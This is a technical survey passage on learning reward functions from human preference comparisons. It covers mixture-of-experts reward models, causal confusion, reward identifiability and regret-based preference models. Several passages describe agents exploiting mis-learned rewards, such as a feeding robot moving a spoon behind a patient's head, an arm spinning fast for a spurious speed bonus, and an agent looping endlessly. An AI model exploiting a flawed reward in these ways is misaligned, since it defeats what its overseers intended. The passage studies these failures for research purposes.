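A single reward model also has to fit answers from people who may judge by different standards. One annotator might care mostly about a steady gait and another about speed. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a mixture of experts, here four parts of a network that each produce their own rewards. A fifth part, the router, takes the whole clip as input and sets each expert's share of the final reward. At first, one expert ended up with the entire share within 1,000 passes through the data, so the researchers added a penalty for using the experts unequally.

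They tested it on 2,000 comparisons per task, collected from 100 crowdworkers. On six running, walking and hopping tasks, the agents scored 84.3 on average, compared with 77.4 for the same network with one expert and 60.7 for a standard per-step model. So most of the improvement came from the transformer and the rest from the mixture. The mixture's advantage was negligible with only 10 annotators and grew as more were added, as expected if it helps with differences between people. When the researchers reversed a further 30% of the labels, the mixture kept 88% of its score and the single expert kept 74%.

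The mixture did not help on every task. It did worse than a single expert at opening a door (75% against 81%), and the simple per-step model did slightly better than both at closing a window. Yuan and colleagues suggest that annotators have little to disagree about in such tasks.

The router receives the clip but not the annotator's identity. It can apply one standard to clips of running and another to clips of falling, but when annotators split evenly over the same pair, it can't do better than a single reward model. The experiments show that the mixture performs better on mixed data, but they don't show that it learns what each group of annotators prefers.

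### Good predictions from the wrong cause

Researchers usually check a reward model by how often it correctly predicts the answers to comparisons it was not trained on. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that a model can do very well on this check and still be useless for training. They used favourable conditions, with 52,326 comparisons per task answered by a program that had access to the true reward, and observations that contained everything the reward depended on. They then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true one.

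| Task | Comparisons predicted correctly | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the reward model scored the failed behaviour higher than the behaviour of the agent trained on the true reward, so poor training of the agent doesn't explain the failures.

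In most of the recorded attempts at the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front, so moving it further toward the back of the head nearly always brought it closer to the mouth. The model learned to reward this backward movement instead of closeness to the mouth. As a result, the agent moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. In the data, faster movement was correlated with slightly higher reward, so the model had learned a small bonus for speed. To use made-up numbers, a bonus of 0.1 per unit of speed would add only 0.2 to the reward for a step at a speed of 2, too little to change many predictions. At a speed of 100 it would add 10, which could outweigh everything else. The test comparisons contained no such speeds, so they could not reveal the error.

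Removing joint angles and speeds from the model's input greatly improved the reaching robot's performance. It didn't help with feeding, because there the model had misused the distance between spoon and mouth, which it needed. Leaving out relevant information did more harm. In one feeding experiment, the success rate fell from 97% to 4% when the reward model's input had no information about the food, and the robot brought an empty spoon to the patient's mouth. An agent trained with the true reward fed the patient without this information, so only the reward model needed it.

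Accuracy was also a poor guide for choosing a reward model. Some models with 99.5% accuracy on held-back comparisons produced worse behaviour than models with 98.5%. A larger network did not reliably help either. However, Tien and colleagues collected all their comparisons before training the agent. In the 2017 procedure, an annotator would soon have seen clips of the spinning arm and could have preferred other clips over them.

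Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, created the problem on purpose. A program labelled clips as better when a robot arm handled the larger of two cubes, and in each task the larger cube always had the same colour. For picking up the cube, the standard model predicted 98% of new comparisons correctly, but only 54%, about chance, after the researchers swapped the colours. A model that worked from camera images fell from 83% to 17%, so it was mostly choosing the smaller cube because of its colour. The effect varied between tasks. For pushing the cube, the model that received positions and other numbers instead of images still scored 99% after the swap.

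Increasing the data from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task barely helped models without extra information, as we would expect from the example of the hop and the landing, but adding a reason to each answer did help. Hwang and colleagues attached the sentence "the cube is larger" to each answer and trained the model to predict the preference using only the part of its internal description of the clip that matched the sentence. They trained it on two tasks together, picking up a cube that was larger when red and placing one that was larger when blue. After the colour swap, its accuracy for picking was 82%, compared with 60% for a model trained on the same tasks without reasons. It was still 78% when only a quarter of answers came with a reason. However, the reasons came from a program that always named the true cause, whereas people may not know or say what swayed them.

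Ties offer another way to separate two features. If the annotator calls a large red cube and an equally large blue one a tie, the loss pushes their scores together, which reduces any reward for colour. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) applies this idea to language models, whose reward models often favour longer answers even when they are no more helpful. It selects the ties that should do most to reduce the model's reliance on such features. Somebody still has to produce pairs that differ in the misleading feature but are otherwise equally good, which is easier for a known problem like length than for one nobody has noticed.

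## What comparisons can and cannot reveal about the true reward

Some errors in a reward model come from having too few comparisons, and more data would remove them. Others would remain after any number of comparisons, because two different rewards can lead to the same answer on every comparison. If those two rewards are also maximised by different behaviour, the agent may maximise the wrong one.

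To test this precisely, Knox and colleagues fix the clip length and imagine a dataset in which every possible pair of clips appears infinitely often, with answers that follow the preference model exactly. The true reward is identifiable if every reward function that best fits this dataset has the same optimal policies as the true one. No real dataset is this complete, but the test shows which problems more data can't solve.

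### Why the learner doesn't need the exact reward

Multiplying a reward function r by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, so a learner that recovers 2r instead of r can still find an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues therefore ask which rewards would produce the same data, and which rewards are equally good for the intended use. The data are sufficient if any two rewards that produce the same data are also equally good for that use.

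Another harmless change is potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Suppose γ is 0.9, and one state has a potential of 10 while all others have 0. Moving into that state adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward. Moving out on the next step subtracts 10, which one step of discounting reduces to 9, so the two cancel. Over an endless trajectory, all the added terms cancel except the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't change.

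Keeping the same optimal policies may not be enough in practice, because training often doesn't find an optimal policy. Two rewards can have the same best policy but rank two mediocre policies differently. Skalse and colleagues suggest that preserving the whole ranking of policies may be prudent.

### Clips of a fixed length

The Bradley-Terry model turns a difference in partial return into a probability P. With unlimited answers, the learner knows P exactly and can work backwards:

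R¹ − R² = log(P / (1 − P))

If the annotator prefers one clip 88.1% of the time, for example, the two clips' partial returns differ by 2. The learner can find this difference for any two k-step clips, but it cannot find the partial return of a single clip.

Two reward functions, r and r′, predict the same answers if and only if their per-step difference, Δ = r′ − r, adds up to the same total over every possible k-step clip, because equal amounts on both sides of a comparison cancel. The simplest case is a constant shift of c per step, which adds ck to both partial returns.

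A difference that varies from step to step can cancel too. Any k + 1 consecutive steps of a trajectory contain two overlapping clips, one without the last step and one without the first. Δ must have the same total over both:

Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δₖ₋₁ = Δ₁ + … + Δₖ₋₁ + Δₖ

Removing the shared terms leaves Δ₀ = Δₖ, so Δ repeats every k steps along any path through the environment. It must be constant with single-step clips, but it can vary within each cycle when clips are longer.

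Suppose a cleaning robot alternates between rooms A and B, spending one step in each, and clips are k = 2 steps long. Every clip then contains one step in A and one in B. A reward of 1 in A and 0 in B gives every clip a partial return of 1, and so does a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B, so no number of two-step comparisons can show which room the annotator cares about. This ambiguity does no harm while the robot has to alternate, because it can't choose between the rooms.

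It can do harm once the robot has a choice. Suppose the robot starts in a hall, chooses which room to enter first, and alternates from then on.

| Step | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Going from the hall to A | 0 | −1 |
| Going from the hall to B | 0 | 1 |
| A step in A | 1 | 2 |
| A step in B | 0 | −1 |

Both rewards give the same partial return to every two-step clip. A clip that enters A and spends a step there gets 1, one that does the same in B gets 0, and any clip that covers both rooms gets 1. But the better starting room is A under the true reward and B under the alternative. With γ at 0.9, starting in A returns 4.74 and starting in B returns 4.26 under the true reward, compared with 4.21 and 4.79 under the alternative.

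The example depends on rigid timing, which is probably rare. Suppose instead that the agent can stand still, repeating the same step any number of times. Δ must have the same total over k idle steps as over k − 1 idle steps followed by some other step, so Δ has the same value for that other step as for idling. Extending the active part of the clip one step at a time shows that Δ is the same for everything the agent can do from there, which leaves only a constant shift. Mixing clip lengths also helps. If some pairs contain two-step clips and others contain three-step clips, Δ must repeat every two steps and also every three, so it must be constant.

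### Constant shifts and episodes that end early

Adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies if the agent can't affect how long a trajectory lasts. In a task of exactly T steps, it raises every undiscounted return by cT. In an endless task with discounting, it raises every return by c / (1 − γ), which is 400 for c = 2 and γ = 0.995.

Many tasks end when the agent succeeds or fails, and in these tasks adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues describe a grid in which every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches its goal. A 4-step route has a return of −4 and a 10-step route has a return of −10, so the shortest route is best. If 2 is added to every reward, each step has a reward of +1, the two routes have returns of 4 and 10, and the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Both reward functions still predict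 the same answer for every pair of clips with the same number of steps.

Christiano's group normalised the rewards, which picks one of these shifted versions, but the annotator's comparisons don't determine which one. In this grid, shifting the mean to zero would give every step a reward of 0, so the agent would get the same total reward whether or not it reached the goal.

Many experiments avoid the problem by making all episodes equally long. Knox and colleagues instead fix the reward at 0 for the dummy steps after an episode ends, and they include pairs in which one clip ends early. Suppose the first clip has three real steps, and the second has one real step and two dummy steps. Adding c to the reward for every real step raises the first clip's partial return by 3c and the second's by c, so the shift changes the predicted answers.

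Anchoring greatly improved the results with human comparisons. Knox and colleagues scored the learned driving on a scale where random driving gets 0 and optimal driving gets 1. Without the early-ending clips, driving learned from a reward fitted under the partial-return model scored −12.7. Including those clips led to near-optimal driving in all ten trials, even with a tenth of the data, about 180 comparisons. A model based on regret scored 0.999 without the early-ending clips, because a shift that changes which actions are best also changes the regret.

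The anchor depends on annotators treating the time after an episode as worth nothing. That would be wrong if, say, finishing a delivery freed the van for another job. The anchoring answers may also not come from people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes datasets of human comparisons with 50 extra pairs, labelled by a program using the true reward, to compensate for the shift problem. Results from such data don't show that human answers alone would have been enough.

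### Fragments of any length

Skalse and colleagues work out what a learner can infer about the reward from unlimited comparisons when the annotator can compare more than fixed-length clips. They assume that noisy answers follow the Bradley-Terry model and that noiseless answers always favour the higher return. They also assume the learner knows the discount rate and how noisy the answers are. A lottery is a set of possible trajectories with a probability for each.

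| Theorem | What the annotator compares | Answers | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | Fragments of any length | Noisy | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| 3.9 | Complete trajectories | Noisy | Potential shaping, if all starting states have the same potential; rewards for unreachable transitions |
| 3.10 | Fragments of any length | Noiseless | At least the scale of the reward, and in some environments everything except order and sign; rewards for impossible transitions |
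| 3.11 | Complete trajectories | Noiseless | At least everything unknown under 3.9, plus the scale |
| 3.12 | Lotteries over complete trajectories | Noiseless | Everything unknown under 3.9, plus the scale |

According to Theorem 3.8, noisy comparisons between fragments determine the exact reward of every transition that can happen. The result about constant shifts doesn't apply here because the two fragments can differ in length. For example, if the annotator prefers a single transition to an empty fragment 73.1% of the time, the transition's reward must be 1. Annotators in the method of Christiano's group compare only k-step clips, so the theorem doesn't cover that method.

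Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories leave more of the reward undetermined, but none of this ambiguity affects the optimal policy. Noiseless comparisons can leave out information that matters. In the worst environments under Theorem 3.10, they reveal only how the transitions rank and which have positive, zero or negative rewards. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 would then be indistinguishable from rewards of 1, 2 and 300. Theorem 3.11 gives only a minimum for what stays unknown. Under Theorem 3.12, preferences between lotteries solve the problem without any noise, but the annotator has to weigh probabilities instead of just watching two clips.

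These results also assume that the agent stays in the environment where people judged it. Rewards for impossible transitions don't matter until the environment changes. If the cleaning robot later gains the option of staying in one room, comparisons made when it had to alternate can't show how good staying would be.

### Why mistakes reveal magnitudes

An annotator who makes mistakes can reveal more about the true reward than one who doesn't. A noiseless annotator always picks the better clip, whether it is better by 1 or by 100, so the answers are only ordinal: they give the order of the clips but not the size of the difference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a noisy annotator picks the worse clip 27% of the time when the difference in reward is 1 and 12% of the time when it is 2. The size of the difference can therefore be estimated from how often the annotator makes mistakes, which means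 noisy answers also contain cardinal information.

The size of a reward matters when an action has uncertain results. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can take a safe action with a reward of 0, or a risky one with even odds of losing 10 or winning r_win. If r_win is 11, the risky action is worth 0.5 on average and is better than the safe one. If r_win is 9, it is worth −0.5 and the safe action is better. In both cases, a noiseless annotator comparing outcomes prefers the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, so even unlimited comparisons of this kind can't show which action is better.

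Noisy answers differ only slightly between the two cases. The annotator mistakenly prefers the safe outcome to the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is worth 9, so the probability of a correct answer differs by about 0.0001. In 10,000 comparisons of this pair, we would expect 0.2 mistakes if the win is worth 11 and 1.2 if it is worth 9. If the annotator also answered at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, it would take about 20 million comparisons for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

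The difference is so small because the rewards are large compared with the noise. If the loss were 1, the annotator would prefer the win to the safe outcome 75.0% of the time if the win were 1.1, and 71.1% of the time if it were 0.9. About 500 comparisons would then give the same precision. So an annotator who is nearly always right provides little information about how much better one outcome is than another.

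Knox and colleagues tested gambles like this on small grids, with 3,000 comparisons each. One cell ended the run with a reward of 50, and one or more risky cells ended it with even odds of a win or a loss. A program answered the comparisons according to partial return. The table shows how many of the ten grids in each setting led to near-optimal behaviour.

| Win | Loss | Noiseless answers | Noisy answers |
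|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −50 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | −1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | −1,000 | 0 | 10 |

In the top row, the order of the outcomes is enough to determine the right choice, because the safe cell beats both the win and the loss. In the next row, the gamble is worth 49.5 on average, so choosing wrongly loses almost no reward. In the other two rows, the win again beats the safe cell and the safe cell beats the loss, but the gamble is on average far better than the safe cell in one and far worse in the other. Learning from noiseless answers failed in both of these rows, and noise helped in only one.

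The order of clips by reward can also be insufficient to identify the best behaviour when outcomes are deterministic. Suppose an agent can finish at once with a reward of −3 or take a two-step route. If each step of the route has a reward of −1, the route is better, with a total of −2. If each has a reward of −2, the total is −4 and finishing at once is better. An annotator who compares single steps without noise prefers a step of the route to the quick finish in both cases. Knox and colleagues give a method for building such examples for any fixed clip length.

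### When the noise doesn't follow the formula

Inferring magnitudes from mistakes works only if people make mistakes in the way the model assumes. Knox and colleagues call this reliance on noise an undesirable crutch. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove that if the formula connecting reward differences to probabilities is unknown, the optimal policy can be impossible to determine, even when there are only two candidate formulas.

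For example, suppose an annotator prefers a win to a safe outcome 99% of the time, and the safe outcome to a loss 75% of the time. A gamble that wins one time in five and otherwise loses is worth taking only if the win is more than four times as far above the safe outcome as the loss is below it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these distances are 4.60 and 1.10, a ratio of 4.2, so the agent should gamble. Under the normal curve that Wilson and colleagues used, they are 2.33 and 0.67, a ratio of about 3.4, so the agent should play safe. Comparing the win directly with the loss could separate the two formulas, which predict that the annotator will prefer the win 99.66% and 99.87% of the time, respectively. But another S-shaped curve could match all three frequencies and still imply that the agent should play safe.

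No simple formula is likely to describe human behaviour exactly. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how wrong a model of that behaviour can be before it leads to faulty conclusions about the reward. Their results concern learning from demonstrations, but the same question arises for comparisons.

Pooling the answers of different people also hides how much each person gains or loses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that two populations can produce the same average choices even though their total welfare differs. Suppose 30% of people gain 10 from option X compared with option Y, and 70% lose 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, X wins 48.8% of comparisons, although it raises the average reward by 2.3. X would win the same share in a population where everyone loses 0.05 from it. A reward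 model fitted to the pooled answers would give Y the higher reward in both cases.

A similar problem affects language models that answer many prompts. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) considers two policies that each give the better answer to a different prompt. Two people can agree about which answer to each prompt is better and still want different policies, because they disagree about which prompt matters more. If the data contain only the order of the answers to each prompt, no method can always choose the policy a person prefers. For example, the data could show which policy gives better medical advice and which gives better recipes, but not that the medical advice matters more.

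### What finite data can guarantee

If the preference model is right and known, a limited number of comparisons can be enough. Wang, Liu and Jin prove this by converting comparisons into approximate rewards, so that an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can use them. Their procedure keeps a set of all the reward functions that still fit the answers, and it compares everything with one fixed reference trajectory. When the algorithm needs a reward for a new trajectory, the procedure does the following:

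1. It checks whether the remaining reward functions nearly agree on how much better or worse the new trajectory is than the reference.
2. If they agree, it returns that difference without asking anyone.
3. If they disagree, it asks for many comparisons of the two trajectories and converts the share of wins into a reward difference.
4. It then discards the reward functions that don't fit.

The algorithm needs no more experience in the environment than it would with real rewards, provided it can tolerate small errors in them. The number of questions depends on how complicated the reward function might be, not on how long the agent trains. The same procedure works for single steps. For a small task with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, reaching a policy within ε of the best takes roughly

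H³SA / ε² episodes and H²S²A² / (α²ε²) comparisons

ignoring constants and logarithms. Doubling the number of states therefore doubles the episodes but quadruples the comparisons. Here the annotator compares single steps.

Here α is the smallest slope of the preference curve over the differences that can occur. If single-step rewards lie between 0 and 1, α is about 0.197 for the Bradley-Terry curve, and 1/α² is about 26. For trajectories whose returns can differ by up to 10, α is about 0.000045 and 1/α² is about 485 million. This is the same difficulty as in the gamble, where the curve is so flat that large changes in reward barely affect the answers.

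The proof also assumes that repeated answers about the same pair are independent. This is doubtful for a single annotator, who will probably remember the last answer or repeat the same mistake. Asking many people would make the answers more independent, but only if they share the same true reward.

Wang, Liu and Jin also cover preferences that no reward can express, such as cycles. For these, they look for the same kind of unbeaten mixture as Swamy and colleagues, and show that finding it amounts to solving a two-player game.

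Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extend these guarantees to larger problems in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner can use general function classes, including neural networks, and learns from comparisons of complete trajectories. They prove that the number of episodes needed grows as it would if the learner received each trajectory's total reward, apart from a factor that depends on the preference model. Their method chooses the reward function and the estimate of future rewards together. They also show that fitting the reward first and then using it to plan exploration can fail, because the agent may keep avoiding the places where its mistake would show. Christiano's group fitted the reward model separately from the policy, so their method doesn't have this guarantee.

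Learning from the total reward of a trajectory can take far more data than learning from a reward for each step. Chen and colleagues construct two-step tasks in which the reward depends on d features. The number of episodes needed grows roughly with d² when the learner sees a reward for each step, but exponentially with d when it sees only the total. Comparisons of complete trajectories reveal less than the totals do, so they are unlikely to avoid this problem. Comparisons of single steps might avoid it, which is an argument for short clips.

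Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study fixed datasets, where the agent can't collect new experience. If each trajectory has only a total reward, the shortfall from the best policy is at most about

H² × √(C / n)

where n is the number of trajectories and C measures how poorly the data cover what the best policy would do. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many trajectories. Ren and Xie show that no method can improve on this rate in general, and that the total costs an extra factor of H compared with rewards for each step. For tasks of 100 steps, that means roughly 100 times as many trajectories. Replacing totals with comparisons keeps the same rate, apart from factors that again depend on the preference model.

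The rate holds only when the goal is a sum of rewards. Ren and Xie also consider tasks in which every step has to succeed and the data show only whether the whole trajectory succeeded. The number of trajectories needed can then double with every additional step, reaching about a million for 20 steps. If people judge long trajectories only as passed or failed, each failure gives little information about which step went wrong.

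Other results concern how the learner collects its comparisons. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, prove that one comparison per episode is enough for the policy's value to approach the best possible value, if the rewards and the environment are smooth enough. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, select batches of informative pairs to compare. In their experiments, the agent needed few comparisons to do about as well as one with access to rewards.

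*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) allows for several annotators whose answers deviate from the ideal, with a limit on the total deviation. Its guarantees concern the probability of each answer, not the reward itself, because the answers depend only on differences in return.

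## What people respond to when they compare clips

Guarantees about learning from comparisons hold only if annotators answer roughly as the preference model assumes. The usual model assumes that they tend to choose the clip with the larger partial return. Knox and colleagues describe a pair of clips that makes this hard to believe. In one, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car about to hit the wall escapes with a scrape. The first clip ends before any penalty, so its partial return is 0, while the scrape makes the second clip's partial return negative. The model therefore predicts that people will prefer the car that is about to crash. An annotator who followed the 2017 instruction to judge only what happens in the clip should prefer it too, but few people would find that natural.

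### Judging clips by regret

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how good the agent's decisions are. Their measure, regret, uses two quantities from reinforcement learning. V\*(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. Q\*(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The regret of a clip is the sum of the differences:

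regret(σ) = [V\*(s₀) − Q\*(s₀, a₀)] + … + [V\*(sₖ₋₁) − Q\*(sₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁)]

Each bracket is 0 if the agent took a best available action and positive if it didn't. The probability of preferring the first clip is again a logistic function, with negated regret in place of partial return:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(regret¹ − regret²))

If nothing in the environment is random and there is no discounting, the values of the intermediate states cancel. With R for the partial return and sₖ for the state in which the clip ends, this leaves

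regret(σ) = V\*(s₀) − (R + V\*(sₖ))

Regret therefore includes the partial return, but it also depends on how promising the situation was at the start and end of the clip. Suppose the car in the example gets a reward of −100 for a crash and −5 for a scrape.

| | Speeding towards the wall | Escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the starting state | 0 | −5 |
| Partial return | 0 | −5 |
| Value of the final state | −100 | 0 |
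| Regret | 100 | 0 |

The escaping car starts with a value of −5 because a scrape is the best outcome still possible, so its regret is zero. With these numbers, the partial-return model predicts that people will choose the speeding car 99.3% of the time, while the regret model predicts that they will almost never choose it.

The two models also make different predictions when the reward is the same at every step. Suppose the agent gets a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal five steps away. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The regrets are 0 and 4, because the agent that walked away has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model predicts that people will choose the clip that moves towards the goal 98% of the time. In chess or football, where nothing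 scores until late in the game, most clips have the same partial return, so the partial-return model can't predict which ones people will prefer.

When outcomes are random, regret doesn't depend on luck. If a lottery ticket is a bad bet, a clip of somebody buying one and winning has a very high partial return, but the same regret as a clip of somebody buying one and losing. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on the question.

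### What regret reveals, and what it asks of the annotator

Partial return can leave the best behaviour undetermined even after unlimited comparisons. Knox and colleagues prove that regret doesn't have this problem. Suppose the comparisons cover every pair of clips of some fixed length, and the annotator chooses the clip with lower regret more than half the time. The answers then rank all the clips. The top clips have zero regret, so they contain only optimal actions. Every optimal action appears in at least one of them, so together they show which actions are optimal in each state. Any reward function that fits the answers must put the same clips at the top, and therefore has the same optimal policies as the true reward.

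The proof works because regret has a fixed minimum of 0 that means the same thing in every state. It doesn't require annotators to make mistakes or the discount rate to be known. In the gamble where a loss costs 10, for example, noiseless comparisons of partial returns could not determine whether a win was worth 11 or 9. An annotator who judges by regret prefers the gamble if a win is worth 11 and the safe action if it is worth 9, whether the gamble in the clip won or lost.

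The regret model assumes that the annotator can recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues accept that this will be less true where people have less expertise, and they compare it to the assumption in imitation learning that people can give nearly optimal demonstrations. Recognising a good decision is easier than making one, but it may still be too hard. Someone comparing two Hopper clips can see which robot fell over, but will find it much harder to tell whether a deep crouch wastes time or prepares a better hop. If the annotator consistently takes the crouch for a mistake, a reward function that fits the answers will make it one. The identifiability proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the annotator's regrets come from the true reward.

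### The delivery study

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The task was the delivery grid, with rewards in dollars. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, a coin added $1, and a roadblock subtracted $1. The researchers designed the grid so that bad driving would be easy to spot but the best route would be hard to work out, which made the test harder for the regret model.

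Each person practised driving the van on teaching maps and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. That left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Since the true reward was known, each preference model needed only one scaling factor, fitted to separate data, to predict the answers.

| Model | Average loss on held-back answers | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
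|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The right-hand column converts each loss back into a probability. The regret model clearly predicts better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because an answer of "same" has a loss of at least 0.69 under either model.

A more direct test looked only at pairs with the same difference in partial return. People still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. Partial return alone can't explain that preference, so this is good evidence that people look beyond the rewards inside a clip. It is weaker evidence that they judge decisions. Because the grid has no randomness, a clip with lower regret also leaves the van better off, counting the rewards collected on the way. The study therefore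 can't distinguish people who judge whether a turn was sensible from people who judge how close the van is to its destination.

The researchers had also taught the participants the reward, so the experiment shows how people choose when they know it. They may judge something like a graceful backflip differently.

To learn a reward function under the regret model, Knox and colleagues had to estimate V\* and Q\* for each reward function they considered during training. Solving the task again after every small adjustment would have taken too long, so they prepared a set of driving policies and recorded what each would encounter from every cell. If a policy would cross six ordinary cells, collect one coin and reach the destination, its value under the taught rewards is −6 + 1 + 50 = 45. To find its value under other rewards, they could multiply the same counts by the new rewards and add the results.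 They used the highest value among the prepared policies to approximate V\*. This shortcut works for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and it depends on having suitable policies in the set.

About 180 human preferences were always enough for near-optimal driving with both the regret and partial return models, although the regret model's average return was nearly always slightly higher. With only 18 to 91 preferences, the regret model reached near-optimal driving more often, so its main advantage was needing fewer answers.

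### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by something like regret, it seems odd that so many systems have succeeded while assuming partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. The standard method looks for a number for each step such that the sums over clips predict the answers. If the answers follow regret, the best-fitting numbers are the negated regrets of single steps, which are known as advantages:

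A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

The agent is then trained on these advantages as if they were rewards. If they are exact, this does no harm, because the best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less. The agent gets the highest possible return, also 0, by always choosing a best action. In a task without randomness, the advantage is the true reward after potential shaping, with V\* as the potential. Using it as the reward also makes learning easier, because each action's immediate score already reflects its later consequences. On a set of small grids, a standard algorithm learned faster from the learned advantages than from the true reward. This training was arguably unnecessary, since the agent could have picked the highest-scoring action in each state without it.

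Small errors in the model's scores can do harm when a task has an end. If the model gives 0.1 instead of 0 to each of two moves that take the van from one cell to the next and back, every round trip earns 0.2. Without discounting, the van then earns the most by going back and forth forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent earns more by finishing, even in a task where it ought to keep going. The 2023 study compared training on the learned advantages with choosing the highest-scoring action. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which approach would perform better. Padding clips that end early with zero-reward steps moved the best score in each state closer to 0 but did not remove the problem.

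The same reading makes sense of an odd practice in chatbot training, where the reward model scores one response and training maximises that score without accounting for later turns of the conversation. This would be short-sighted if the score were a reward, but it is reasonable if the score is an advantage, which already includes the response's effect on the rest of the conversation. Knox and colleagues still warn that these results don't justify trusting the partial-return model, because the bias for or against ending a task is hard to predict.

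### Teaching annotators to follow the model

Researchers can try to change how people answer to fit the model, instead of changing the model to fit people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports several attempts on the delivery task. In one, people saw each clip's partial return or regret as they compared clips. In another, they learned to calculate one of these values and practised with feedback before the comparisons began. A third changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives asked which path had better immediate outcomes, to encourage answers based on partial return, or which reflected better decision-making, to encourage answers based on regret.

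| Intervention | People per group | Moved answers towards partial return? | Moved answers towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same task | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different task | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly |

Showing people the number isn't possible in practice, because it requires the true reward. Training them is possible, but people who had learned to calculate regret on the delivery grid did not answer more in line with it when they moved on to a game with a spaceship. They reported more trouble concentrating and following the method than people trained on partial return. The researchers attribute this to the mental effort and suggest teaching regret as an intuition instead of a calculation. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people's answers fitted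 the regret model better than the answers of people trained on partial return fitted the partial-return model.

Another wording was tested in a version of the grid with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people weigh the rewards in the clip together with where the van ended up, including luck. Instead, it moved their answers significantly towards regret, which leaves luck out. Asking about better decision-making, which was meant to move answers towards regret, had no significant effect.

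These results are probably weaker than they look, because the statistical tests compared individual answers, and answers from the same nine or ten people aren't independent. The clearest finding is that people's answers can change even when the reward they are working from stays the same.

### The case for keeping partial return

Partial return is much simpler to use than regret, because the learner doesn't have to work out the best possible behaviour under each candidate reward. A later method, contrastive preference learning, partly removes this advantage. It assumes that people's answers reflect regret and learns the policy directly from them, without estimating optimal values. However, it produces no separate reward function for a person to inspect or reuse.

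Partial return also seems easier for people to follow when they are trained to. It leads to different judgments from regret. Someone judging by partial return would rate winning the lottery above losing it, while someone judging by regret would consider buying the ticket a mistake either way. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* suggests deliberately collecting both kinds of answer, since together they contain more information than either alone.

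Since both models did well on the delivery task once there were enough comparisons, partial return is a sensible default when comparisons are easy to collect and the task has a fixed length. The case for it is weaker when comparisons are hard to collect, or when clips regularly stop just before something important happens. But the delivery grid is tiny and its reward has only a few features, so we can't tell from it how much the choice of model would matter for a robot that learns from camera images.

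### Clips that look alike

Researchers often measure annotators' errors by comparing their answers with the benchmark's reward. This counts every disagreement as a human mistake, though the benchmark may reward something the annotators were not judging.

Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, asked people to compare clips of simulated robots and grouped the pairs by how far apart the clips' returns were. The smaller the difference, the less often people agreed with the benchmark. For the running cheetah, people were told to prefer the clip in which it ran as fast as possible, which is much the same criterion the benchmark uses. Most of these disagreements are therefore probably mistakes by people who couldn't see a small difference in speed. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern, and a wrong answer about two nearly equal clips matters little by itself.

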